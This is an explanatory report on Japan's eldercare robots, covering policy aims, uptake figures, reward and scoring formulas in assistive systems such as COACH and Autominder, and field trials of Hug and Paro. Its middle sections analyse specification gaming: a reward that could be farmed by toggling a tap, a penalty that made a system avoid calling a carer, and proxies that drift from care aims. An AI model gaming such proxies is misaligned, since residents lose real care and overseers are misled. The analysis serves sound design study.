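# What deployed eldercare robots reveal about specifying and overseeing care objectives

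## What are care robots, and what were they supposed to achieve?

Care robots are machines that help older people with everyday activities, or help the staff who look after them. Examples include powered suits that care workers wear when lifting someone, bed sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up at night, and furry toy animals that respond to stroking. Japan has subsidised, tested and deployed them for more than two decades. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a study of several hundred Japanese nursing homes, reports that few other countries have adopted them widely.

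Researchers disagree about the results. The ethnographer James Wright concluded that the push into automation often had unintended consequences and sometimes made more work for staff (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023, cited in Taipei Times, 2026). Eggleston and colleagues found that nursing homes with robots had less difficulty keeping staff. Neither finding settles whether the robots improved care, which no machine can measure directly. Before an engineer can build a robot, a ministry, manufacturer or nursing home has to specify which task it should do and how to judge whether it has done that task well.

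### The definition and the devices

Japan's health ministry defines a robot as an intelligent mechanical system with three parts: a sensor system that gathers information, a control system that makes decisions and a driving system that operates the machine (translated in Vogt and König, 2021, *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan*). A care robot is one that either helps care workers directly or helps a frail resident become more independent.

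In practice, the definition is looser than it sounds. Official statistics count monitoring systems as robots, and they are the most common type. In one such system, a bed sensor registers that a resident's weight has shifted, and software classes the movement as sitting up. The system's only action is to send an alert to a care worker's phone. When Vogt and König toured four care facilities in 2019, most of the robotic devices they saw were monitoring devices, other sensors and robotised wheelchairs.

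In 2017 the ministry listed ten types of care robot. Five provide physical help or monitoring: wearable transfer aids for staff, non-wearable transfer aids, mobility aids, toileting aids and monitoring systems. Four others support communication, dementia therapy, rehabilitation and taking medicines, and the tenth covers everything else. Four broader groups are enough for most purposes.

Transfer robots help staff lift or move a person, for example from bed to wheelchair. Panasonic makes a robotic bed that turns into a wheelchair, and had begun shipping it to Taiwan by 2018 (World Economic Forum, *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens*, 2018). Wearable versions, such as Cyberdyne's HAL exoskeleton, support the care worker's body instead.

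Mobility robots help residents themselves to move about, use the toilet or bathe. One example is the self-driving wheelchair from the company Whill; the newsletter thecaregiverspace, in *Care robots*, describes how the rider picks a programmed destination on a touch-screen. (The Japanese government's own category for outdoor mobility aids is narrower. It covers a motorised walking frame that pushes uphill and brakes downhill, and it excludes anything a person rides.)

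Monitoring robots are sensors in or near the bed, with software that alerts staff when a resident gets up, falls or may need help. A typical example is Paramount Bed's Nemuri Scan, a panel under the mattress that detects body movement.

Communication robots talk with older people, entertain them or comfort them. Paro, a robotic seal, was in use as a "therapy animal" in about 400 Danish homes for older people by 2018. Pepper, a humanoid robot from SoftBank, is better known but has fared worse, and SoftBank has discontinued it. In April 2026, a Taipei Times columnist described one that sat slumped in the corner of a care facility until someone rebooted it to lead an exercise class, with a human handler next to it doing the same movements.

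### A Japanese nursing home

Most of the evidence comes from residential homes that operate under Japan's long-term care insurance, a public scheme that began in 2000. The local government assesses each applicant and assigns a care level from 1 to 5. The state sets the prices, so a home cannot charge more for offering better care or buying a new machine. Homes compete on location, convenience and reputation. The two main types, both non-profit by law, are special nursing homes, where residents typically stay for the rest of their lives, and geriatric health facilities, which provide three to six months of rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. Special nursing homes run at about 97% occupancy.

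Each home must have at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. The health ministry relaxed this ratio in 2024 for some homes that use technology. Most homes employ more people than required. Eggleston and colleagues found an average of 1.2 residents per care worker or nurse in special nursing homes, but that figure includes everyone on the payroll, and far fewer people are on duty at any one time.

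Care homes struggle to find and keep care workers. These workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. In December 2024 the sector had one applicant for every 4.25 vacancies, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *AI robots might be the key to caring for Japan's elderly* (2025) reported, and foreign workers still made up less than 3% of the workforce in 2023. In 2024 the average care service, with a staff of about 32, lost 4.9 employees and hired 4.6, according to the full report of a national survey, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業一式 報告書（案）* (2026). Officials project a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

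Robot policy addressed back pain more directly than any other complaint. In 2015 the government put the share of care workers with backache at 70%, but back pain is a smaller part of the staffing problem than one might infer from that figure. In a ministry survey, 14.3% of those who had left care work gave lower back pain as a reason. In a 2015 survey of nearly 6,700 care staff that Vogt and König cite, dissatisfied workers complained more often of low wages (57.4%), which a robot that ended back pain would not raise, than of physically and mentally hard work (48.3%).

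### What the government said robots were for

The list of tasks for robots goes back to 2011, when the health ministry asked 220 managers and care workers where they most needed help. They named moving residents, toileting, bathing, everyday living and support for people with dementia. The ministries used these answers, none of which came from residents, to choose which fields of development to fund.

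The Robot Strategy that Japan's Cabinet Secretariat published in 2015 gave the fullest statement of purpose. Its basic policy for nursing and medicine was to help people keep living independently in a place they know, even once they need care. The government also stated the expected benefit of each kind of device. Mobility aids would let older people go shopping alone, toilet aids would let people who have trouble reaching the bathroom live in comfort, and monitoring systems would let people with dementia stay in their own homes. Transfer and bathing aids would lighten the load on staff.

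Three of those five aims concern the older person's life, but the numerical targets for 2020 measured acceptance of robots and staff health. The government wanted the share of people willing to use robots when giving care to rise from 59.8% to 80%, and the share willing to have robots used in their own care to rise from 65.1% to 80%. It also wanted transfer robots to reduce care workers' risk of back pain to zero. No target measured whether older people went shopping alone, stayed at home longer, or felt comfortable on the toilet. Whether a programme met these targets therefore would not show whether it had improved residents' lives.

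Care robots were also meant to save labour. The strategy kept to the principle that people give care, but its goals included care homes that needed fewer workers. For some politicians this was the main attraction. A senior legislator of the governing Liberal Democratic Party told one of the two researchers, Vogt or König, in 2006 that robotics would mean Japan did not have to admit foreign care workers. Another purpose was to develop a domestic industry. The world market for care and disability robots was worth only $19.2 million in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum, but the economy ministry expected the domestic industry alone to reach 400 billion yen ($3.8 billion) by 2035.

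The strategy was also more realistic about technology than its reputation abroad suggests. The government said that nursing homes could never afford a humanoid able to lift a person in its arms, and it asked manufacturers for cheap devices with only the strictly necessary functions.

The stated aims have since shifted toward residents. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry revised the priority list in *ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野の改訂について* (2024). They named residents' quality of life as a goal, to be reached through independence and social participation, alongside the quality of care and a lighter load for staff. They also replaced "robot technology" in the list's title with "care technology" and added three fields: physical training, nutrition and dementia support. Since April 2025 the list has had nine fields and 16 items, some of them pure software.

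### Spending and uptake

By 2018 the national government had spent more than $300 million on research and development for care robots. Subsidies for buyers started later and were modest. From 2015 the national government gave each prefecture a fund for improving long-term care, and prefectures could use part of it to subsidise robots. In 2017 a typical subsidy covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), and was first come, first served. On average, prefectures planned to subsidise about one robot for every five nursing homes. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had a subsidy scheme.

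The share of nursing homes that reported using a robot of any type rose from 17.6% in 2016 to 26% in 2017. The latest national figures come from a survey that Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare ran between September and November 2025 and summarised in *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026). The table shows them alongside the 2017 results from Eggleston and colleagues and the fiscal 2022 rates from the ministry's overview of the priority fields, *介護テクノロジー利用の重点分野の全体図と普及率*.

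| Share of homes or services with the device | 2017 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | 30.0% | 47.2% |
| Bathing | 2.9% | 11.2% | 26.2% |
| Transfer | 7.7% | 9.7% | 15.8% |
| Moving about | 0.8% indoors, 0.5% outdoors | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Communication | 2.8% | no separate figure | 2.9% |
| Toileting | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.2% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The 2017 sample consisted of 857 nursing homes, while the 2025 sample of 2,565 residential services also included short-stay centres and group homes for people with dementia. The 2025 bathing figure probably includes some mechanical baths that the 2017 survey would have classed as ordinary equipment, since 270 of the 1,499 services that reported a bathing device had first installed one before 2011, when the priority list did not yet exist. Surveys of workers give different figures again. In a 2018 poll by the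 recruitment service Helpman Japan, which Vogt and König cite, 57.7% of respondents worked somewhere with robotic devices. The often-quoted finding that about 90% of special nursing homes now have care technology includes record-keeping software and staff intercoms.

Even so, the growth in monitoring devices is too large to be an artefact of sampling, while communication robots have hardly spread. Adoption is also more limited than the percentages suggest. Only 32.9% of services with monitoring devices had enough to watch every resident individually, and the ministry counts a device as adopted once a home has brought it in, whether or not staff still use it.

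The 2025 survey also asked homes why they had bought their devices, and respondents could give several reasons. For transfer devices, 94.1% named a lighter physical and mental load for staff, and 46.0% named better care. For monitoring devices, the figures were 86.2% and 55.0%. Better care was the top reason only for rarer devices, including communication robots (82.7%) and toileting aids (71.2%). The most widely adopted devices were therefore mostly those that managers bought mainly to help staff. That need not be bad for residents, since exhausted care workers are unlikely to be gentle, and price and technical maturity surely affected the choice too. But the purchases reflected the same priority as the 2015 target on back pain.

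### Specification, proxy measures and oversight

Three terms help in describing how an aim such as "care" reaches a machine, and what happens to it on the way.

Specification means turning an aim into functions, measures or rules that a machine can follow. The aim might be to get a frail woman out of bed in the morning without hurting or frightening her. Gifu Prefecture's *「ロボット技術の介護利用における重点分野」の定義* lists three official requirements for wearable transfer aids: the device reduces the load on the carer's lower back, the carer can put it on and take it off alone, and it works for transfers between bed, wheelchair and toilet. An engineer can build to these requirements and an inspector can check them, but they don't cover the woman's fear or comfort.

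A proxy measure is something countable used in place of an aim that nobody can measure directly. A home that wants its residents to sleep well might count how often they leave their beds at night. The count falls if residents sleep soundly, but also if they lie awake and stay in bed because they know a care worker will rush over if they get up.

Oversight is how people notice, correct or stop what a robot does, both during a shift and over the whole time a home uses it. A care worker exercises oversight when they answer a bed sensor's alert at night, find that the resident has only turned over, and reset the sensor. A manager does so when they decide, six months later, that the false alarms are no longer worth the trouble. A robot can also change the oversight it depends on. In the 2025 survey, 77.6% of services with monitoring devices still made regular night rounds for the residents who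 needed them, while 20.0% had no such rounds and went to rooms individually, for instance when a sensor responded. If a sensor misses a fall in the second group, staff have no scheduled round on which they would find the resident.

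## How does "good care" become something a machine can pursue?

A robot cannot act on an aim as broad as "good care", so people rewrite the aim in stages. Officials choose which tasks to fund, manufacturers decide what a device will do, and programmers choose what it measures and how it responds. Each stage makes the aim easier to build for and test but leaves something out. Lifting is a useful example because it was among the first tasks the Japanese government funded and researchers have published a formula for scoring robots on a simple form of it.

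### From public aim to lifting score

The public aims were independence for older people and enough staff to look after them. Robots were only one response to the staff shortage. Vogt and König list others, including bringing in care workers from Southeast Asia and encouraging women and older people to take up care work. Once officials handed the problem to engineers, it no longer included pay or the number of people on a shift.

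The funded task area was "transfer", and the only benefit officials had named for it was a lighter load for staff, which left out the resident's experience. The people who would use the devices then had little say in their development. James Wright spent three months with the engineers running the national care-robot project at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. In *Relatives and Robots*, a published conversation with the anthropologist Jason Danely, he recalled very little connection between these engineers and the end users.

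Manufacturers then turned the task into a device function. Hug, a robot in Wright's study, lifts people so that care workers don't have to do it by hand. This function is as narrow as the official requirements for wearable aids.

During an ordinary transfer, staff and residents joke and gossip, and care workers often pick up early signs of a health crisis from small changes in how a resident behaves. The roboticist Andrew Hundt (2024) notes in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, that Hug's function includes none of this. The design also doesn't allow for differences between bodies, or for the work of moving the robot into place before a transfer.

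With Hug, a care worker is still in the room and can supply much of what the specification omits, for example by waiting until the resident is ready or stopping if she winces. A robot that lifts on its own needs sensor readings and a rule or score instead. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) provides both for a small lifting task. It presents a simulator in which virtual robots learn to help virtual people with six activities, such as eating, dressing and washing in bed. In the lifting task, a person lies in bed with their right arm hanging over the side, and the robot has to lift the arm and lay it next to their torso.

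The robot receives the positions of its own joints and tool, the force on the tool, and the positions of the person's wrist, elbow and shoulder. It has no reading for pain, or for whether the person wants their arm moved. At each moment the simulator calculates:

score = task reward − (w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + w₇C₇)

The task reward rises as the robot reaches the arm and lifts it towards the torso. Each C measures something that people presumably dislike, and each w is its weight. The designers switch off terms that do not apply to a task.

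| Penalty for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving the robot's tool fast | 0.25 |
| Applying force away from the place that needs help | 0.01 |
| Applying more than 10 newtons near that place (about the weight of a litre of water) | 0.05 |
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
| Clothing pressing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

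Each weight in the table multiplies a quantity with its own unit, so the weights don't show that a spill is a hundred times worse than a push. Task reward can offset any discomfort penalty, so a rougher movement scores higher if it earns enough extra reward. In addition to the penalties, Erickson and colleagues limited the strength of the robot's motors.

The researchers call the penalties "human preferences", but they chose the terms and weights themselves, as a baseline for all six tasks. The virtual person has no other preferences. In some experiments this person also learns to move, and the researchers train person and robot on the same score. This raised task success by 30.4% on average, but it also means that the person's goals always match the robot's, and the person can never prefer to be left alone.

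The simulator does not model injury either. If the simulated person's arm bends into a position that a real arm could not reach, the simulator puts it back where it was a moment before. Only the force and pressure terms penalize the robot for wrenching the arm.

A newer simulator, *Assistax* (2025), handles contact differently. The robot earns the full reward for touching the person with a force of 1.5 to 3.5 newtons, and less for a lighter or heavier touch. But the designers still picked that range, and the preference score is still a weighted sum of terms for speed, force, touch and efficiency.

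### Care as a series of tasks

Wright calls the thinking behind such designs "algorithmic care," which treats care as "a series of discrete physical and verbal tasks." On this view, carers move, feed and clean a body, and a machine that can perform the same tasks can provide the same care. Wright thinks this leaves out the skilled part of the job, which is communicating with residents and building relationships with them.

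Danely points out that care institutions, and even home-care services, already divide care into discrete tasks and treat each one as unskilled. This makes the work look like something a robot could do even before roboticists get involved.

The political theorist Joan Tronto gives a fuller account of care in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), dividing it into four phases. Someone notices a need, someone takes responsibility for meeting it, and someone does the work competently. Finally, the person who receives the care responds, and the carer heeds that response, which is the only way to tell whether the care met the need.

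Imagine a woman who normally gets up at seven but is still in bed at eight, facing the wall. A care worker notices and decides it is their job to find out why. The woman says her hip hurts. The care worker helps her up more slowly than usual, sees her grip the rail, and lets her sit down again. A transfer robot could help only with the physical lift. A bed sensor could help the care worker notice, but only if someone had already decided that staying in bed late was worth an alert.

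Danely's research with unpaid family carers in Japan suggests that they share this philosophical ideal. They talked most about touch and physical closeness, and about being able to respond to the other person's feelings and rhythms.

However, Hundt expects roboticists to defend algorithmic care by saying that they must first learn to handle basic physical movement in cluttered rooms and can develop more comprehensive designs later. Dividing a task into steps can also be the right way to help, since people with advanced dementia often need someone to guide them through washing or dressing one step at a time. And Tronto's account offers engineers little guidance when needs conflict, such as when a reminder would protect someone's health but irritate them and make them feel less independent. Designers of reminder and prompting systems have tried to write down these trade-offs.

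### When to remind someone

Autominder is a program that reminds older people with memory problems about daily activities such as drinking water, eating and using the toilet. Researchers developed it in the early 2000s for a mobile robot called Pearl. In *Autominder*, Pollack, Brown and colleagues set out four aims for the reminders. They should make the person aware of planned activities, satisfy both the person and their caregiver, avoid making the day less efficient, and avoid making the person too reliant on them.

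If the first aim were the only one, a program could easily meet it by announcing every activity at the earliest possible time and repeating itself until the person complied. But it might interrupt their favourite television programme, or send them to take their medicine and then, as soon as they had sat down again, to the toilet. They would also never get the chance to remember anything for themselves.

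Autominder starts from a daily plan that the caregiver enters in consultation with the older person. The program stores the plan as limits on times. "Toileting should begin between 11:00 and 11:15", for example, becomes 660 ≤ start ≤ 675, in minutes after midnight. It then drafts a set of reminders, tries out changes such as moving or deleting one, scores each version and keeps the best. McCarthy and Pollack (2002), in *A Plan-Based Personalized Cognitive Orthotic*, give the scoring rule. A plan that omits a reminder for a critical activity scores minus infinity. Any other plan collects points as follows:

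- For each reminder close to the time the person prefers, add w_pref × the gap between the two times. A similar term covers times that the caregiver recommends.
- For each reminder that comes after the time when the person usually does the activity, add w_exp.
- Add weighted terms for how far the reminders depart from the best spacing, both between repeats of one activity and across the whole day.
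- Add (number of activities − number of reminders) ÷ number of activities.

The aim of avoiding over-reliance becomes a bonus for waiting until after the usual time to give a reminder, since the person may have acted unprompted by then. The aim of avoiding annoyance becomes, in part, a bonus for fewer reminders. For example, a day with 20 activities and 12 reminders earns 0.4 points. McCarthy and Pollack acknowledge that these criteria "stand in" for the actual goals, because they had no way to measure directly how effective a reminder was.

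Even a simple rule is easy to get wrong. Read literally, the first line of the published formula does not reward punctual reminders, because a reminder at exactly the preferred time has a gap of zero and adds nothing to the score. If w_pref is positive, a reminder a few minutes off scores higher than a punctual one. If it is negative, a punctual reminder scores no better than one several hours off, which also adds nothing. McCarthy and Pollack clearly meant to reward closeness, and the working program may well have done so.

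The program also depends on Pearl's sensors, which reported little more than which room the person was in. In one example from Pollack and colleagues, a person due for a toilet reminder at 11:00 enters the bathroom at 10:40 and stays for a few minutes. Autominder may infer that they have used the toilet, cancel the reminder and schedule the next visit for about 13:40. If they only washed their face, someone with urinary incontinence goes three more hours without a reminder. When the sensor data don't show what happened, Autominder may ask the person, which brings back some of the annoyance the score was meant to avoid.

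Evidence that Autominder gave good reminders is limited. The team simulated eight kinds of user under four reminder strategies and asked nursing faculty to rank the results. Autominder's strategy was clearly better in the more realistic of two test cases, but results were mixed in the simpler one. In June 2001 the team also tested an earlier version, running on the robot Pearl, at a retirement community in Pennsylvania. The volunteers were enthusiastic, but the test mainly checked whether the software and robot worked together and whether older people would accept them. The early versions left out medicine reminders because of safety concerns.

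### When to call a carer

COACH, developed in Toronto, helps people with dementia wash their hands. A camera above the sink tracks the person's hands, and the system decides from moment to moment whether to wait, give a spoken prompt, show a video or call a carer. Autominder's formula compares plans for a whole day, whereas COACH's has to account for what might happen next.

For this its designers used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions without full information. The system cannot be sure whether the tap is running or whether the person knows what they are doing, so it keeps a probability for each possible situation. It chooses actions to maximise

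expected total = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where each R is the reward at one moment and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers have to supply the rewards. Boger, Poupart and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, published in 2005, used these values:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishing the whole task | +300 |
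| Completing a step for the first time | +3 |
| General, moderate or specific prompt | −4, −5 or −7 |
| Calling the carer (in the evaluation) | −1,000 |

The words "for the first time" matter. Without them, the system could collect points each time someone turned the tap off and on again.

The penalty for calling the carer mattered even more. The model assumed that a call always led to clean hands, so each call earned 300 points but lost 1,000. Leaving the person with dirty hands carried no penalty, so it scored about 700 points better than calling. Boger and colleagues chose the 1,000-point penalty so that the system would never call during the evaluation. They wanted to compare its prompts with a professional caregiver's, and the judges were not supposed to know that a computer had chosen any of them. Calling a carer played a central role in the later clinical trials.

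An actor played the person with dementia, and 30 professional caregivers rated videos of the sessions. They preferred the human's prompting on all five criteria, although they found the computer's adequate. They also commented on things the rewards did not cover. They wanted a friendly voice, positive feedback, and someone to check the water temperature before the person put their hands in. The system also could not answer when the actor asked where the soap was.

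*Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a later version whose rewards take more account of the person being helped. More specific prompts still carry larger penalties, because they can make people feel less independent, and the penalty for any prompt is larger if the person is aware of what they are doing. Giving two prompts in a row adds a further penalty. Calling the carer carries a large penalty if the person is aware or responsive to prompts.

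In simulation, the policy the computer worked out from these rewards scored about 4.8, while a policy of always calling the carer scored about −105. That gap follows largely from the penalty the designers set for each call, so it doesn't measure whether carers are good for people with dementia. Simple hand-written rules scored 4.6, so most of the benefit came from deciding what to value, and the 42 hours of computing that produced the better policy added little.

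Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008), in *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, tested this version with six residents of a Toronto care facility. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, with two-week periods of ordinary help from a carer alternating with two-week periods of COACH. Among the five residents with moderate dementia, the number of steps completed without human help rose from 4.4 to 4.9 out of five. Interactions with the carer fell by about 60%. (The paper also prints 66%, but its figures for individual residents support the lower number.)

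Two residents account for nearly all of that fall. One went from an average of 1.95 interactions per session to none, and the other from 4.10 to 1.33. Two others had needed almost no help to begin with. The fifth ignored COACH's prompts to use the soap and responded only when a human asked, so her carer interactions hardly changed. The published table lists her as completing every step independently, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of her results. The one resident with severe dementia needed about 15 interactions per session with or without COACH.

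The set-up also made it likely that the carer would help less. She stayed and helped as usual without COACH, but with it she left the room and came back only if the system called her or she was worried about the resident. Her absence may have helped some residents, since COACH waited longer than most carers would, and people who paused for a few seconds sometimes carried on by themselves. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of leaving people alone for longer.

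The researchers also used "independence" to mean specifically independence from human carers. A resident who completed a step because COACH told them to still got the top score, for complete independence. The system's rewards favoured the same kind of independence.

Accuracy, too, depended on what the researchers counted. They judged 77% of COACH's decisions correct, but most of those were the 433 occasions when it correctly gave no prompt. When it did give one, it was wrong slightly more often than right, with 152 false alarms and 147 correct prompts. 107 of the false alarms told residents to use the soap, often after they had finished washing. The designers had made the system's confidence that the task was complete fall gradually, so that it could recover from its own mistakes, and when people dried their hands slowly, its estimate had time to change. One resident responded to mistaken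 prompts by asking what she had done, and then told the system to shut up. The published reward does not distinguish an unnecessary prompt that only wastes time from one that makes someone think they have done something wrong.

### Ranking duties instead of adding points

When a system reduces everything to a total, it can be hard to see why it chose one action over another. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, kept the considerations separate. Their eldercare robot can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage with the patient, warn a patient who has refused medicine, notify a human overseer or look for a new task. It compares these actions against seven duties:

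- honour commitments
- stay ready for use
- minimise harm to the patient
- maximise good to the patient
- respect the patient's autonomy
- minimise time without interaction
- prevent long periods of immobility

The robot receives information about the situation from its sensors and the overseer, for example that a patient has refused medicine. It uses this to calculate how strongly each action would satisfy or violate each duty, which gives a table with one row per action. It then compares the rows using an ethical principle, which is a set of thresholds for how much better an action must be on some duties to justify being worse on others. The Andersons derive this principle from example cases in which ethicists agree on the right action.

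Suppose a patient refuses a mild painkiller. In this invented example, accepting the refusal scores +1 for autonomy and −1 for avoiding harm, while notifying the overseer scores −1 for autonomy and +1 for avoiding harm. If the ethicists think a small harm does not justify overriding a patient, the robot accepts the refusal. If the medicine is for a serious heart condition, accepting the refusal might score −2 for avoiding harm, and the same principle could favour notifying the overseer.

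In Scientific American, the Andersons described an early version that decided only whether and when to repeat a medicine reminder, and whether to accept the patient's refusal. They believed it was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated robot and a real one, and argued that such a principle can also justify what the robot does. That is an advantage over COACH's rewards. A family could learn that the robot called a nurse because of the risk of harm, and could argue about whether the risk was large enough.

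Someone still has to decide that refusing a painkiller counts as −1, and the thresholds settle the same trade-offs that weights do in the other systems. The duty to minimise time without interaction stands out because it treats company as good for the patient. But engaging with the patient is one of the robot's own actions, so it can apparently fulfil the duty itself, even on a day when no human visits.

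### What does a visit cost?

This invented example has the same structure as COACH's rewards. A robot is helping someone with a task. Finishing the task adds 10 points to the robot's score. Giving a prompt subtracts 1 point and works half the time. Calling a carer subtracts *c* points and always works.

If the robot calls at once, it scores 10 − *c*. If it prompts once and then calls if necessary, it pays 1 for the prompt. Half the time the person finishes and the robot earns 10, and half the time it has to call and earns 10 − *c*. The expected score is

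−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − *c*) = 9 − 0.5*c*

This is greater than 10 − *c* whenever *c* is more than 2.

| Cost of calling (*c*) | Call at once | Prompt first, then call if needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| −1 | 11 | 9.5 |

So the robot delays human contact whenever *c* exceeds 2. If every further prompt also worked half the time, it would keep prompting and never call. In practice, someone who has ignored three prompts will probably ignore a fourth. Another prompt with probability *p* of working is worth trying only when *c* is greater than 1/*p*. Residents in the COACH trial completed the step after 30 of 147 correct prompts, or about one in five, which would raise the threshold from 2 to about 5. For the resident who responded only to humans, *p* was close to zero for the soap step, so the robot would call the carer immediately at almost any sensible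 value of *c*.

The value of *c* depends on which effects of a visit the designer counts. Suppose the carer's time is worth 3 points. A designer who counts only staff time sets *c* at 3, and the robot prompts the resident first. A designer who also thinks a few minutes of conversation are worth 2 points to the resident sets *c* at 1, and the robot calls the carer at once. If the resident is lonely and the visit is worth 4 points to them, *c* is −1, and the robot should call even if the resident could have managed alone. The sensors, the prompts and the resident's abilities are the same in all three cases.

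Setting *c* high need not be callous. Hoey and colleagues note that depending on a carer can make people feel angry and helpless, particularly in the bathroom, and someone who hates being watched at the sink may gladly accept several prompts to avoid it. The same person might welcome a visit at lunch. A single fixed penalty for human contact will therefore be wrong for some residents, and for most residents some of the time.

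Developers can use data to model how people respond to prompts, but not to model the rewards, according to Boger and colleagues. Observing more handwashing would therefore not show how heavily to penalise a prompt. Caregivers also struggled to put numbers on the value of partial success or the penalty for a prompt, although they could often recognise a good policy when they saw one. The team therefore planned to show caregivers how the system behaved and adjust the rewards to fit their criticisms. Four years later, Hoey and colleagues were still setting the rewards by hand, and they listed finding a better way as one of the major remaining challenges.

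## What happened when three robots entered one nursing home?

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese nursing home whose staff tried out three commercial robots on top of their ordinary work: the lifting robot Hug, the robotic seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. According to Allison's (2024) review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's book about the project, the home's director decided after six-week trials that none of the robots had saved enough staff time.

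Wright did 18 months of fieldwork in Japan between 2016 and 2020, including his three months with the engineers of the national care-robot project. At the home, which he calls Sakura, he observed staff before the robots arrived, while they were there and after they left. In *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, a podcast interview, he told Marx that he had been "quite naively optimistic" when he started, and that he changed his mind as he watched people use the robots.

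### The engineers and the home

The engineers administered the project's funding and helped the private companies developing the robots to manage their work and test their devices. Wright knew of only one occasion in three months when the engineers visited a care home and met the people who would use the robots. Marx recalled from the book that some developers who visited a home did not talk to the residents and met only male staff, and Wright agreed.

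Wright told Danely that the engineers did not necessarily share the government's grand visions of a robotic future and mostly wanted to get on with their own projects. One of them admitted, "I don't know whether robots are a practical solution" (quoted in Marshall, 2023, *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*).

Sakura is a special nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, just south of Tokyo. In a 2019 article on the trials, Wright counts 80 residents, a few of them on short stays, and 37 care staff, about half of them temporary or part-time. He gave Marx lower figures, about 60 residents and 25 staff. The residents' average age was 89 and their average care level was 3.9 out of 5. Almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability, and more than half used wheelchairs. Most of the care workers were middle-aged or older women, and some were men who had lost manufacturing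 jobs.

The home followed a strict timetable, with shared meals at set hours and a recreation session in the afternoon. Care workers talked to residents almost constantly, even while they brushed someone's teeth or lifted them out of bed. A machine that took a care worker's attention for a few minutes could therefore leave a resident with less company, even if every task still got done.

### Hug

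Staff at Sakura lifted residents by hand. A resident who could not get up alone needed eight lifts a day, Marshall reports, and Allison puts the total at 400 a day. Together the figures imply about 50 such residents, which is plausible for a home of that size where more than half used wheelchairs. Over 80% of the care workers told Wright that they had back pain. (Marshall gives 86%. Allison mentions back problems in 58%, perhaps because the book counts more than one kind of complaint.)

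Hug therefore looked like the robot most likely to succeed. It is a heavy, boxy machine with an arm at the front. A care worker positions the resident over the arm and presses a button to raise it. The worker then wheels the machine to a bed, chair or toilet and presses another button to lower the resident.

Staff turned against Hug almost immediately. They said that it looked frightening and that residents would not like it. When residents tried it, a couple found it uncomfortable and others said it was fine. The care workers took the complaints as decisive, arguing that if Hug was uncomfortable, it was not safe to use.

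Some of their objections were practical. Staff could not leave Hug in a corridor or a bedroom, because a resident might trip over it, bump into its edges or press a button by mistake. Someone therefore had to fetch it before every lift and take it back afterwards. It was too big for parts of the building, and Hundt describes it causing traffic jams in the corridors. It was also poorly suited to the variety of residents' bodies.

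Small delays matter when a home does 400 lifts a day. If fetching and returning a robot added one minute to each lift, staff would need another 6 hours and 40 minutes every day, most of one person's shift. This calculation is only an illustration, and one machine could never have done all 400 lifts. But it shows why a device that works well in a demonstration may not save time on a ward.

The other objections were moral. Care workers told Wright that they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that Hug moved people around "like a piece of luggage". They thought this was disrespectful to older people. According to Hundt, some also felt that it diminished the value of their work and their pride in it.

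A smaller, faster robot might overcome the practical objections, but it would still replace a care worker's arms with a machine. The moral objections would also apply to equipment other than robots. Many care workers in Japan do not use slings or other simple lifting aids, and Wright agreed with Marx that this was a major issue at Sakura. A home that already used hoists for most transfers might have judged Hug mainly on speed and price.

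Hug was probably the most firmly rejected of the three robots. The care workers had good reasons for refusing it, but the original problem remained. Most of them still had back pain, and residents still depended on workers who were hurting themselves by lifting them.

### Paro

Paro did much better at first. It is soft and about as warm as a body, and it responds to touch by crying, barking and wiggling its tail. It also eventually responds to a name if people keep using the same one. Staff and residents found it cute. It seemed to require less work from staff than the other robots, since they could put it on a table in front of people and do something else.

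Within a few days this proved too optimistic. One man found the zip underneath Paro and tried to take its skin off, which would have exposed the machinery. He used a wheelchair and sat in a corner of the room. Staff considered this dangerous, so they moved Paro to a table he could not reach.

The other difficulty was harder to solve. A resident with dementia, whom the book calls Ito, was fond of animals and formed a strong bond with Paro. She spent a lot of time with it, wanted to eat with it and spoke to other people less often. Wright told Marx about a woman, evidently Ito, who would put Paro on her lap, wheel herself back to her room and put the robot to bed. She talked to it there, often in tears. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her.

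Staff disagreed about what this meant. Some thought that Paro was "really good for Ito" and gave her stimulation. Others felt uneasy seeing her with it and worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw into her room and "into her own world". Because some staff saw her time alone with Paro as company and others saw it as isolation, a record of how long she spent with it could not have settled the disagreement.

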